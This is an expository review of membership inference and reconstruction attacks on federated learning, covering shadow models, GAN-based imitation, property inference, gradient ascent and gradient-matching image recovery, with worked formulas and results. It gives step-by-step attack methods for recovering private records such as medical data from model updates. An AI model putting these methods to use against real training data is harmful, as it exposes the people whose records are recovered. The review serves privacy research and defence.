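# Membership inference and reconstruction attacks on federated learning: how the research has developed since 2018

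## Federated learning and what its updates reveal

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate holders, called clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends a central server only an update, which is either the resulting change in the model's parameters or the gradient used to compute that change. The server combines the updates and sends out the improved model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones in mind. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues reported in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) that Google was using the method for its Gboard keyboard and Apple for its "Hey Siri" voice classifier. Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues described in *The Federation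 Strikes Back* (2024) how 20 hospitals used it to train a shared model that estimates how much oxygen COVID-19 patients in the emergency department will need.

In federated learning, clients keep their training records and send out model updates computed from them. Since about 2018, researchers have tested how much an attacker can learn about the records from these updates. Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the training data. A reconstruction attack goes further and recovers the records themselves, or close likenesses of them.

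### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, and Avent and colleagues divide each round into five steps. The server selects some clients, such as phones that are idle, charging and on wi-fi. Those clients download the current model and a training program. Each client computes an update on its local data. The server then collects the updates and combines them, usually as an average weighted by how many records each client holds. Finally, it applies the combined update to the shared model. In a typical phone deployment, 50 to 5,000 devices take part in a round, and training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

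What exactly a client sends depends on the algorithm. The starting point is the gradient, a list with one number for each model parameter. Each number gives the rate at which the loss (the model's error on some set of records) changes as that parameter changes. In FedSGD, client k computes the gradient gₖ of its average loss over one batch of records and sends it. The server takes a single step against the weighted average of all the gradients:

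wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · Σₖ (nₖ / n) · gₖ

Here wₜ stands for the model's parameters in round t, nₖ for the number of records client k holds, n for the total number of records across all clients, and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size.

In FedAvg, a client takes many such steps before it sends anything. A client with 600 records that makes five passes over them in batches of ten takes 5 × 600 / 10 = 300 steps, and the server receives only the net change. McMahan and colleagues designed FedAvg to reduce communication, and it needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than FedSGD-style training. It also gives an attacker less information, because the 299 intermediate models stay on the client.

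Researchers often draw two further distinctions. Cross-device training involves huge numbers of phones or similar devices, any of which may take part only once. Cross-silo training involves a few organisations, perhaps 2 to 100, that have plenty of data and take part in every round. In a horizontal split of the data, clients hold the same kind of information about different people, as several hospitals do with their patient files. In a vertical split, clients hold different information about the same people, as when a bank has their accounts and a hospital has their medical records.

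### Who could attack, and what they would gain

Membership inference can be harmful when the dataset is itself sensitive. In *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2024) describe a model that predicts cancer. Anyone who finds out that a person's record helped to train it may infer that the person has cancer. In a federation of hospitals, the attacker can then try to find out which hospital held the record, which would reveal where the patient was treated.

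A reconstruction attack recovers training data without needing a candidate record to test. If a hospital trains on chest scans and sends an update after each batch, a successful attacker recovers the scans as images without having any of them beforehand.

The server's operator is best placed to attempt either attack, because in plain federated learning the server receives each client's update separately in every round. Another client sees much less, since it receives only the shared model, which combines everyone's updates. It can still compare successive versions of that model and subtract its own contribution, which in a federation of two leaves the other client's update. An eavesdropper on the network sees whatever passes through the tapped connection, which may be the outgoing model, one client's returning update, or both.

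Attackers also differ in whether they interfere with training. A passive attacker follows the protocol and analyses what arrives, and researchers call a server run this way "honest-but-curious". In *Inverting Gradients*, Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) allow such a server to store and study each user's update, but not to alter the model's architecture to suit the attack or send out parameters that training did not produce. An active attacker does interfere. A malicious server can send a client a model built to make its update more revealing, and a malicious client can upload a doctored update and watch how the shared model changes in later rounds. Which kind of attacker a result assumes matters, because Geiping and colleagues describe their own attack as near-trivial without the restrictions on the server.

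### Why an update can reveal data

McMahan and colleagues presented the update as the minimum needed to improve the model, and noted that it can never contain more information than the raw data. But a footnote in the same paper gives a case where it contains not much less. If the model's input is a list of which words occur in a text, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user entered. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) explains the mechanism for a keyboard model that predicts the next word. Common designs have at least one parameter for each word in the vocabulary whose gradient is non-zero only when that word is the input, so if a user never typed "biopsy", the phone sends a zero for that word's parameter.

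Recovering a medical record or an image takes a little algebra. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives all the inputs. Neuron i multiplies the input vector x by its own row of weights Wᵢ and adds a bias bᵢ:

zᵢ = Wᵢ · x + bᵢ

The weights and the bias affect the loss L only through zᵢ, so the chain rule gives

∂L/∂bᵢ = ∂L/∂zᵢ

∂L/∂Wᵢ = (∂L/∂zᵢ) · x

The gradient of the weight row is the bias gradient times the input x. The update contains both gradients, so dividing the weight row's gradient by the bias gradient recovers x.

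Suppose a patient's record consists of three measurements scaled to lie between 0 and 1, (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), and the bias gradient for some neuron is −0.4. The gradient of that neuron's weight row is then −0.4 × (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) = (−0.08, −0.20, −0.36). The server operator receives both gradients and can divide the row by −0.4 to recover the three measurements, without guessing or knowing in advance what such records look like. The division requires a nonzero bias gradient. With the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative outputs with zero, the record therefore has to activate the neuron (Diana, Nusser and colleagues, 2025, *Cutting Through Privacy*).

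Phong, Aono and colleagues had already warned in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption* (2017) that shared gradients could leak local data to an honest-but-curious server. Geiping and colleagues later generalized this by proving that, for a single record, an attacker can use the gradients to compute the input to a fully connected layer anywhere in the network, unless those gradients are zero.

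A gradient usually contains the same information many times. One of the networks that McMahan and colleagues trained to recognise handwritten digits has 199,210 parameters, but each image has only 784 pixels. The network's first layer is fully connected and has 200 neurons, so the gradient from a single digit contains a scaled copy of the whole image for every neuron that the digit activates.

This recovery is harder in real training. When a gradient averages several records, the division returns a weighted mixture of them. Most image classifiers also begin with convolutional layers, which process small patches, and place the fully connected layer at the end, where the division recovers an intermediate summary of the image rather than its pixels. Much of the research since has tried to overcome these two obstacles.

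### How researchers measure success

The oldest measure of membership inference is accuracy. Researchers test the attack on equal numbers of members and non-members and count the correct answers, so guessing gets 50%. But most attacks give each record a score and label every record above some threshold a member. A lower threshold correctly identifies more members (a higher true-positive rate) but also mislabels more non-members (a higher false-positive rate). The area under the curve (AUC) that plots one rate against the other summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

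*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) criticizes the use of accuracy and AUC to evaluate attacks because both are averages, while privacy breaches happen to particular people. In its example, an attack that identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about the rest has an accuracy of 50.05%. An attack that is right 50.05% of the time about every user has the same accuracy but is practically useless.

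Carlini and colleagues then tried a simple real attack, which predicts that a record was in the training data when the model's loss on it is low. The attack was 60% accurate against an image classifier. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where its predictions should have been most reliable, only 48% of those it labeled as members were members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found no members. They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%.

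False accusations matter so much because most records in practice are non-members, a point that *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2020) made in criticizing earlier studies. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 people whose records a hospital used in training and 100,000 whose records it did not. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack wrongly accuses 1,000 non-members. If it also correctly identifies 100 of the members, only one accusation in eleven is right. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, with the same 100 members found, half of the accusations are right.

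Researchers usually score a reconstructed image by comparing it with the original. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the mean squared error between the two images' pixels in decibels, relative to the largest possible pixel value. For pixels between 0 and 1, a mean squared error of 0.01 gives 20 decibels and 0.001 gives 30, so higher means closer. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows, and equals 1 for identical images. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) feeds both images to a trained neural network and measures how far apart the internal activations are, so lower means closer.

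These scores do not always match how good a reconstruction looks. Geiping and colleagues found that their reconstructions from a trained network looked better than those from an untrained one, although their average PSNR was lower (13.95 decibels against 19.83). Reconstructions with poor scores can also leak information. Zhao and colleagues point to experiments in which recovered images with a PSNR below 12 and an SSIM below 0.2 were still good enough to improve a model trained on them. Some researchers instead report a success rate, such as the share of reconstructions whose nearest match in the batch is the true original. None of these measures establishes whether someone could recognise the patient or read the diagnosis from a reconstructed medical scan.

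### Secure aggregation and differential privacy

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates, which is enough for training because training uses only the average. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017), each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two clients hold 5 and 8 and agree on 30, the server receives 35 and −22, which still sum to 13. (The real protocol does this arithmetic modulo a fixed number, so that each masked value on its own looks random.) The remaining clients can help cancel the masks of phones that drop out midway. With about a thousand clients and a million parameters, the protocol uses 1.73 times the traffic of sending the updates openly. The server still sees the sum,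 so in the keyboard example the operator learns that someone in the group typed a certain word, but not who.

Differential privacy puts a provable limit on how much one person's data can change the output of a computation. A randomised training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for every set S of possible outputs,

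P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Engineers usually achieve differential privacy by clipping each contribution to a maximum size and adding random noise. In federated learning, as Avent and colleagues define it, the two datasets being compared, D and D′, differ in all the records of one client, so the guarantee is stronger than one that hides a single record. Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, a membership inference attack's true-positive rate cannot exceed e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can find at most about 0.27% of the members. With ε = 8, the limit at that false-positive rate is nearly 300%, so it does not constrain the attacker.

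NIST's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning*, by Joseph Near and three co-authors, calls protecting the updates during training input privacy, and protecting the data from people who study the finished model output privacy. Secure aggregation provides only input privacy. Differential privacy provides output privacy, and it can also protect the updates from the server, depending on who adds the noise. If the server adds it after combining the updates, its operator has already had access to them without noise. The clients can add noise themselves before sending, but Avent and colleagues warn that adding enough to protect each client separately often makes the model much less useful. One compromise is for every client to add a little noise and for secure aggregation to hide the individual updates, so that the server receives only a sum with enough combined noise to protect the clients.

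## The first attacks, 2017 to 2019

In April 2017 Google announced that it was testing federated learning on its Android keyboard. McMahan and Ramage (2017) wrote in the announcement, *Federated Learning*, that phones could now improve a shared model while keeping their data, "all while ensuring privacy". Google had designed secure aggregation to hide each phone's update but had not yet put it into production. Shokri and Shmatikov (2015) had made a more careful claim in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning* about an earlier, similar system, in which each participant uploads only a selected fraction of its gradient. They wrote that the only leakage was "indirect, via a small fraction of neural-network parameters". This limited sharing reduced accuracy only slightly. On handwritten digits, sharing 10% of the parameters produced a model that was 99.14% accurate, compared with 99.17% for one trained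 on pooled data and 93.16% for participants working alone.

McMahan and colleagues also expected individual records to be harder to recover from an image model's summed gradients than from word counts, though they acknowledged that attacks were possible. Several research groups soon tested how much an attacker could learn in practice.

### Membership inference with shadow models

Membership inference on neural networks began with models trained in one place. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) assumed an attacker who can only submit a record to a model and read the probability it returns for each class. Models are often more confident on their training records than on new ones, but the attacker does not know what this difference looks like for the target model. The attacker therefore trains "shadow models" on similar data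 to imitate the target. Knowing which records trained the shadow models, the attacker can use their outputs to train a classifier that distinguishes members of the training set from non-members, then apply it to the target's outputs. Shokri and colleagues tested this on a model that sorted shoppers into 100 purchasing styles, which Google's commercial training service had built from 10,000 purchase histories. With 20 shadow models, the attack found 99.4% of the members (its recall), and 93.5% of the records it labelled as members were members (its precision), compared with 50% for guessing. Precision fell to 65.7% on a model of Texas hospital stays, and to 50.3% on a model that predicted income from census data. Much of the difference came from overfitting, which means that a model does better on its training records than on new ones. The purchase model was 99.9% accurate on its training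 data and 65.9% on new data, while the income model scored about 84% on both. *ML-Leaks* (2018) simplified the attack by using a single shadow model, and a simple threshold test in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) came close to the original attack's accuracy.

### Imitating another client's data

A client in federated learning has more information than Shokri's attacker, because it receives the model's parameters and gets a new version every round. In *Deep Models Under the GAN*, Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017) used this access to produce images resembling another client's data. They did so with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator tries to tell those images from real ones. The discriminator normally needs real images to learn from. Hitaj and colleagues'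 attacker didn't have to supply any, because it used the shared model as the discriminator, and the other clients had already trained that model on their own images.

Suppose the victim holds images of the digits 1 and 3, and the attacker holds only 1s and wants to know what the 3s look like. In each round, the attacker does the following:

1. It downloads the shared model and trains a generator until the model classifies the generated images as 3s.
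2. It gives these fake 3s a false label, for a class that does not otherwise exist.
3. It trains its local model on them, along with its own data, and uploads the result.

In the next round, the victim's local training has to separate real 3s from the fakes under the false label, so the model must learn finer details of the real 3s. The attacker gets those details by downloading the next version of the model. Without the false label, the attacker still recovered recognisable digits, but they were less clear.

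Hitaj and colleagues ran the attack on Shokri and Shmatikov's own code. In a test with two participants and handwritten digits, it worked even when each participant uploaded and downloaded only 10% of the parameters. They then took a set of 400 photographs of 40 people and gave each of 40 honest clients one person's photographs. The attacker, a forty-first client with no data, still produced a recognisable likeness of a victim's face.

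Differential privacy did not stop the attack by Hitaj and colleagues. The version they tested protected single records, but the attack exploits what the images of a class have in common. The privacy budgets were also very loose, at 10 or 100 for each shared parameter. At a budget of 0.01 the attack failed, but only because the model no longer learned anything. Secure aggregation would not have helped either, because the attacker looks only at the shared model. Hitaj and colleagues concluded that collaborative training was less desirable than handing the data to a company, because every participant in a federation is a possible intruder, whereas a company is only one.

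The experiments did not fully support that conclusion. The attack produces a typical member of a class, so it reveals more about individuals when the class is narrower. In the face experiment each class was one person, so any typical image had to look like that person. Melis, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, tried a GAN attack on a model that classifies faces by gender. It produced a generic female face, which did not show whether a particular woman's photograph had been in the training data. They also knew of no real deployment in which one participant holds all the data for a class, as the attack assumes.

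Averaging is another obstacle, because everyone else's updates dilute the effect of the attacker's fakes. Wang, Song and colleagues (2018) ran Hitaj's attack with 20 clients in *Beyond Inferring Class Representatives*, and the generated faces never became recognisable. They therefore moved the attacker to the server, which can single out one client.

Their attack also trains a GAN, with a discriminator that copies the shared model except for its output layer. The new output layer answers three questions about an image: which class it belongs to, whether it is real, and whether it came from the victim or from another client. For real images the server can use the test set that it keeps to check the model's progress. It has no images from the victim, however, so it has to invent stand-ins. It starts from random noise and adjusts a set of images X until training on them would give nearly the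 same update as the one the client sent:

minimise over X: ‖u − u(X)‖₂ + λ · TV(X)

Here u is the client's real update and u(X) is the update that the invented images would produce. TV(X), the total variation, grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels, so penalising it favours smooth images over noisy ones, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Wang and colleagues used these images only to train the discriminator on what the victim's data look like. In 2019, *Deep Leakage from Gradients* used the same matching step as a standalone attack.

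The server can do all this passively. In an active version, it isolates the victim by sending it a separate copy of the model that receives no updates from other clients, so the GAN reflects only the victim's data.

Wang and colleagues gave the victim's data a distinguishing feature and checked whether it appeared in the generated images. In a test with ten clients holding handwritten digits, they rotated the victim's digits, and the generated digits were rotated too. In a test with ten clients holding photographs of faces, only the victim had pictures of people wearing glasses. The attack generated images of those people with their glasses, but its images of other people were badly distorted.

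They also reported inception scores, which are high when a standard image classifier recognises the images confidently and the images vary. With 20 clients, the passive attack scored 1.42 and the active one 1.61, against 1.18 for Hitaj's attack. But the victim's real photographs scored 1.55, less than the active attack's imitations, so the score does not measure how closely an image resembles the original. The evidence that the attack recovers a client's actual records is a side-by-side comparison of pictures, again of digits and faces, where any two members of a class look alike.

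### Words, places and people in an update

Melis and colleagues looked for information about particular records that does not apply to the records' whole class. Their attacker is an ordinary client that subtracts its own contribution from each change in the shared model to get the other clients' combined update.

For models trained on text or locations, membership inference takes little more than this subtraction. These models begin with an embedding layer, a table with one row of numbers for each word or place. Only the rows for words in a batch change, as with "biopsy" in the keyboard example, so the attacker gets a list of the words in each batch. To test whether a review was in the training data, the attacker checks whether all its words appear together in at least one of those lists.

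Melis and colleagues tested this attack on 17,938 Yelp reviews of medical specialists and on the places that 15,548 Foursquare users had visited in New York City. They split each dataset evenly between one target and one attacker and trained for 3,000 rounds. The attack never misses a member, because all the words of a training record must appear together in some batch. It does produce false positives, which become more common as batches grow, because a longer list of words is more likely to include every word of a review that was not in the training data.

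| Batch size, Yelp reviews | Precision | Batch size, Foursquare | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 92% | 100 | 99% |
| 64 | 84% | 200 | 98% |
| 128 | 75% | 500 | 91% |
| 256 | 66% | 1,000 | 76% |
| 512 | 62% | 2,000 | 62% |

One defence is to train only on common words or places, which cannot identify anyone. Cutting the Foursquare vocabulary from 30,000 places to 1,000 lowered the attack's precision from 91% to 52%. It also lowered the AUC of the model, which predicted users' gender, from 0.64 to 0.50, no better than guessing. A model that judged the sentiment of student reviews lost less performance. Cutting its vocabulary from 4,000 words to 500 lowered its AUC from 0.91 to 0.84 and the attack's precision from 94% to 82%.

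Melis and colleagues also introduced property inference to federated learning. The attacker tries to learn whether some of a client's records have a property unrelated to the model's task, such as showing a person with glasses. It needs example data with and without the property. In each round, it uses the current model to compute gradients on batches of both kinds. Once it has enough of these labelled gradients, it trains a classifier on them to recognise the property, then applies the classifier to the updates it observes.

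The main test used photographs of faces and two clients, a target and an attacker. Half of the target's batches contained only photographs with a given property, and the attacker had to pick out those batches. While the clients trained a gender classifier, the attacker identified batches of photographs of Black people with an AUC of 1.0, although race and gender had a correlation of only −0.005 in the data. Across 16 combinations of task and property, the AUC was at least 0.91. Melis and colleagues traced the attack's success to the network's lower layers, which group images by many kinds of features. Only the last layers sort images by the label the model is trained to predict.

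The attack can also work on mixed batches. In a gender classifier trained on photographs of celebrities, the attacker could detect a particular person's presence in a batch with an AUC above 0.8 for three of the five people tested, even when half the photographs showed someone else. With reviews, the attacker recognised each tested author with an AUC above 0.95 when that author had written only 30% of the batch. Melis and colleagues also added a person's photographs to the target's data in some rounds and removed them in others, and the scores from the attacker's classifier rose and fell accordingly. Tracking when someone appears in the data could reveal, for example, whom a user met on a trip.

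An attacker can infer the property more effectively by interfering with training. It trains its local copy of the model to recognise the property as well as to do the main task, and uploads the resulting updates. The shared model then learns to separate records with the property from records without it, and the gradients other clients compute on the two kinds of record also become easier to tell apart.

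These attacks become harder with more participants, because the attacker sees only the sum of the others' updates. For the face photographs, the AUC was around 0.8 with 12 participants and fell as more were added. Some review authors remained easy to identify among 30 participants, probably because they used unusual combinations of words. The attacker learns still less under FedAvg, because each update covers a client's whole dataset. In tests with three and five participants, where 80% of one client's photographs showed the same person, the attacker could detect the presence of two people but not of two others.

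### Testing membership from gradients

The word-list test works only on models with an embedding layer, and only with small batches. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) presented a membership attack for any neural network, including those trained by clients that send one update after a full pass over their data.

The attack works because training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the training records, which pushes the gradient of the loss on those records towards zero. The gradient on a record outside the training data shrinks only to the extent that the model generalises to it. An attacker who has the parameters and a candidate record can compute the record's gradient, and a small gradient suggests that the record was in the training data.

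Nasr and colleagues did not set a threshold by hand. They trained a neural network to make the decision, and gave it these inputs for each candidate record:

- the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters of every layer;
- the activations, meaning the outputs of every layer, including the final prediction;
- the loss itself;
- the record's true label.

A separate component of the attack network processes each kind of input, layer by layer, and a final component combines the results into the probability that the record is a member. In federated learning the attacker sees the model many times, so it computes the inputs for several rounds and feeds them in together. The attack network can then use changes in a record's loss and gradients during training.

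They first tried the attack on finished models trained in one place. The activations of hidden layers added almost nothing to what the final prediction already revealed, but gradients raised the attack's accuracy from 67.6% to 73.4% against a model of purchase histories, and from 63.3% to 68.3% against a model of Texas hospital stays. Overfitting alone did not explain the leakage. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the ResNet and DenseNet networks had similar gaps between training and test accuracy (16 and 18 percentage points). The attack was 64.3% accurate against ResNet and 74.3% against DenseNet, which has 15 times as many parameters and so more capacity to memorise.

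Their federated experiments had four clients, which trained with FedAvg and sent an update after every pass over their data. The attacker was either the server (the "global attacker") or one of the clients (the "local attacker"). The server could test each client's model from each round. A client could test only the averaged model, so it could learn that one of the other clients held a record, but not which one. Both attackers observed five rounds, spread over training.

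Either one can also take an active part with an attack called gradient ascent. Where ordinary training subtracts the gradient, the attacker adds it for a candidate record x:

W ← W + γ · ∂L(x)/∂W

Here W is the model's parameters, L(x) is the loss on the record x, and γ is the step size. The step increases the model's loss on x. The attacker then uploads the changed parameters if it is a client, or sends them to the clients if it is the server, and repeats this every round. If a client has x in its training data, its local training quickly reduces the unusually high loss, and the gradient on x drops sharply. If no client has x, the gradient on x keeps growing. After a few rounds, the gradients for members and non-members differ much more than they would in ordinary training.

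The server can also isolate the target client by withholding the averaged model, so that the client continues training from its own model. Without the other clients' updates mixed in, that model fits the client's records more closely and retains more information about them. The server can combine isolation with gradient ascent.

The table gives the accuracy of each attack. AlexNet is an older image network than DenseNet, and the models for hospital stays and purchases are fully connected networks.

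| Data and network | Server, passive | Server, gradient ascent | Server, isolation | Server, both | Client, passive | Client, gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 85.1% | 88.2% | 89.0% | 92.1% | 73.1% | 76.3% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 79.2% | 82.1% | 84.3% | 87.3% | 72.2% | 76.7% |
| Texas hospital stays | 66.4% | 69.5% | 69.3% | 71.7% | 62.4% | 66.4% |
| Purchases | 72.4% | 75.4% | 75.3% | 82.5% | 65.8% | 69.8% |

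A server that only observed training did better on the photographs than any previous attack on the finished models, because it saw the same records influence the model repeatedly. On the hospital and purchase data it did slightly worse than against a model trained in one place, which Nasr and colleagues attribute to averaging. The photographs were also the easiest data to attack because AlexNet overfits badly. The version trained in one place was 99% accurate on its training images and 44% accurate on new ones. The hospital data, where revealing membership would do the most harm, leaked the least information about membership.

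The passive server's accuracy against AlexNet rose from 57.4% when the five rounds it observed came from the first 25 to 85.1% when they ran from round 100 to round 300. Early in training, a model learns what images of a class have in common, and it fits the unusual images only later. An attacking client's accuracy against AlexNet fell from 89.0% in a federation of two clients to 67.2% in a federation of five.

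### What the attackers needed

By early 2019, research had shown that keeping records on the device was not enough to keep them private. Without breaking the protocol, both the server and an ordinary client could learn things from the updates that they could not have learned from the finished model's predictions. Sharing only part of the gradient did not help much. In one experiment by Melis and colleagues, when clients sent 10% of their gradients, the attacker's AUC for guessing where a text's author came from fell only from 0.93 to 0.84.

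But these federations were much smaller than those made up of phones. Nasr and colleagues tested at most five participants, Wang and colleagues 20, Melis and colleagues 30, and Hitaj and colleagues 41. Attacks by clients generally weakened as the number grew. Nasr's attack was strong because of repeated observations, which a server can't make of a phone that takes part only once. The results apply much better to a handful of hospitals that train together for hundreds of rounds.

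Even in a small federation, a client that detects a record or a property often cannot tell which participant it came from. Melis and colleagues noted that the client can work this out from outside knowledge, such as knowing that a new participant joined just before a face first appeared in the updates.

The attackers also needed a good deal of data to begin with. To find a person in someone else's photographs, Melis's attacker needs other photographs of that person. Nasr's attacker needs more data than that. In the federated experiments, the attack network learned from known members that made up half of each client's data: 4,000 of 8,000 hospital records, and 15,000 of 30,000 photographs. An outsider would rarely have half of a hospital's patient list. Nasr and colleagues also designed a version that needs no known members, and it was nearly as accurate against finished models (71.0% on purchases,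 compared with 73.4%), but their federated results come from the version that needs them.

Those results are also accuracies on equal numbers of members and non-members, a measure that Carlini and colleagues later criticised. If the passive server had the same error rate on purchase records from both groups, and it tested ten non-members for every member, only about one in five of the records it labelled as members would be members. Later membership attacks on federated learning had to deal with this problem.

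Small federations were the easiest to attack and also the hardest to defend. In theory, client-level differential privacy would have limited every attack that Melis and colleagues devised. But when they tried it on the face photographs with up to 30 participants, the model failed to train, because the noise needed to hide one client among so few drowned out the others' contributions. They believed the method would need at least thousands of participants to give reasonable accuracy.

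## Reconstructing images by matching gradients, 2019 to 2025

The attacks of 2017 and 2018 could show what a class of images looked like, or whether a record was in the training data, but they gave little evidence that an attacker could recover a client's actual images. In June 2019, Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) at MIT reported recovering them using only the shared model and one gradient. Their paper, *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, turned the matching step from Wang's GAN attack into a standalone attack.

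### Searching for an image with the same gradient

The attacker has the model, and can therefore compute the gradient that any image and label would produce. In a network that begins with convolutional layers, dividing one gradient by another does not return the pixels, so the attacker guesses and corrects:

1. Fill an image with random noise and choose a random label.
2. Compute the gradient of the model's loss on this invented pair.
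3. Measure the squared distance between that gradient and the client's.
4. Change the pixels and the label slightly, in the direction that reduces the distance, and go back to step 2.

Written as an objective, this is

minimise over x′, y′: ‖∇W(x′, y′) − ∇W‖²

where ∇W is the gradient the client sent and ∇W(x′, y′) is the gradient of the invented image x′ and label y′. Ordinary training keeps the data fixed and adjusts the model. This attack keeps the model fixed and adjusts the data. It can work because a gradient usually has far more entries than an image has pixels, so few images fit all of them.

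Step 4 requires second derivatives of the loss. ReLU makes these discontinuous, because its slope jumps at zero, so Zhu and colleagues replaced it with the smooth sigmoid function. They also removed the strides, which make a convolutional layer skip positions in the image. All their tests used untrained networks with random weights.

Under these conditions, they recovered handwritten digits, house numbers, small photographs and faces that looked almost identical to the originals. The mean squared error was below 0.03 on all four datasets, compared with more than 0.2 for an earlier GAN attack. The same procedure recovered sentences from a language model.

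Batches were harder to reconstruct than single images. Eight images can be ordered in 40,320 ways, all of which give the same average gradient, and Zhu and colleagues suspected that this made it hard for the search to settle on a direction. The search converged when they updated one invented image at a time, but the attack still worked only on batches of up to eight images and resolutions of up to 64 × 64 pixels.

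They also tested defences. Adding noise with a variance of 10⁻² to the gradients stopped the attack but cut the model's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 76.3% to 45.3%. With a variance of 10⁻³, accuracy was 73.3%, but the images remained recognisable. Setting the smallest entries of the gradient to zero looked like a better defence, because the attack failed once a client had zeroed more than about 20% of the entries.

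### Reading the label first

The search often settled on the wrong label, and then on a poor image. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, showed that there was no need to search for the label at all. A classifier gives each class a score and converts the scores to probabilities. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of class i is

gᵢ = pᵢ − 1 if i is the true class, and gᵢ = pᵢ otherwise

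where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to class i. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, only the true class has a negative derivative. If a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and the third is correct, the derivatives are 0.2, 0.5 and −0.7.

The client does not send these derivatives, but it sends the gradient of the last layer's weights, in which the row for class i is gᵢ times the layer's input. After a ReLU or sigmoid, the input has no negative numbers, so the row with negative entries identifies the label.

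In 1,000 runs per dataset, this rule found the right label every time. The joint search had found it in 89.9% of runs on handwritten digits, 83.3% on CIFAR-100 and 79.1% on a set of faces with 5,749 identities. Knowing the label also made the search for the image faster. For one face image, the search took 90 iterations to reach a quality that had previously taken 200. However, the rule needs a separate gradient for each record, which a client does not send if it averages gradients over a batch.

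Most later attacks recover the labels first and then search for the images alone, by solving some version of

minimise over x: D(∇W(x, y), ∇W) + λ · R(x)

D measures the distance between gradients. R(x) is a regularisation term that encodes the attacker's prior. It is large when x does not look like plausible data, and λ sets its weight. Much of the progress after 2020 came from better choices of D and R.

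### Matching the direction of the gradient

The 2019 attack had worked on smooth, untrained networks, and Geiping and colleagues found that it failed on more realistic ones. They thought that the squared distance was partly to blame. Training shrinks the gradients of records that the model has learned, as Nasr's membership attack exploits, so a gradient's length mostly indicates how far training has progressed. Its direction says more about the image. They therefore measured the angle between the two gradients:

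D = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a is the gradient of the invented image and b is the client's. D is zero when the two point the same way, whatever their lengths. For R they used total variation, Wang's smoothness penalty. They also replaced the optimiser, L-BFGS, which relies on smooth derivatives, with Adam, a standard method for training neural networks, and gave it only the sign of each derivative.

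The table gives the average PSNR, in decibels, for 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, each attacked separately.

| Network | Squared distance, L-BFGS | Cosine distance, Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Small sigmoid network, untrained | 46.25 | 18.00 |
| Small sigmoid network, trained | 13.24 | 18.08 |
| ResNet, untrained | 10.29 | 19.83 |
| ResNet, trained | 6.90 | 13.95 |

Zhu and colleagues' older method was far better in the one setting they had designed it for, and worse everywhere else. Geiping and colleagues reversed their own changes to it one at a time, testing each on a trained ResNet-18 with ten images. Their full method scored 20.12 decibels. It scored 19.96 without the smoothness term, 15.13 with squared distance, and 5.13 with L-BFGS. The smoothness term therefore contributed almost nothing here, and the optimiser contributed most.

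They then recovered single ImageNet photographs, which are much larger, from a trained ResNet with 152 layers. Two pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, came out clearly, while a picture of a black swan leaked almost nothing usable. The trained network also made reconstructions look more typical of their class. A capercaillie's feathers came out bluer than in the photograph, and objects changed position or appeared twice.

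In a batch of 100 small photographs, most reconstructions were unrecognisable, but a few still showed the object clearly. Averaging gradients over a batch therefore protects some people much better than others, and a client cannot easily predict which people will be better protected.

### Batches of ImageNet photographs

Before *See through Gradients* (2021), nobody had recovered full-size ImageNet photographs from a batch of more than one. In that paper, Yin, Mallya and colleagues attacked batches of 8 to 48 photographs, each 224 × 224 pixels, using the gradients of a ResNet-50 that already classified ImageNet with 71% accuracy.

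Yin and colleagues first had to recover the labels from an averaged gradient, in which positive contributions from other images can cancel the negative ones that mark a true label. They found that the negative contributions are usually larger in magnitude, so they took the most negative entry in each class's row of the gradient and chose the classes with the lowest values. For batches of 32, this recovered 99.3% of the labels, compared with 89.9% for a direct extension of the single-image rule.

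The method assumes that no two images in a batch share a label. Yin and colleagues expected this to hold for random batches much smaller than the number of classes, which was 1,000. It nearly always holds for a batch of 8. But if all classes are equally common, a random batch of 48 contains a repeated label about two-thirds of the time. A client whose images mostly belong to one class will have repeats in almost every batch.

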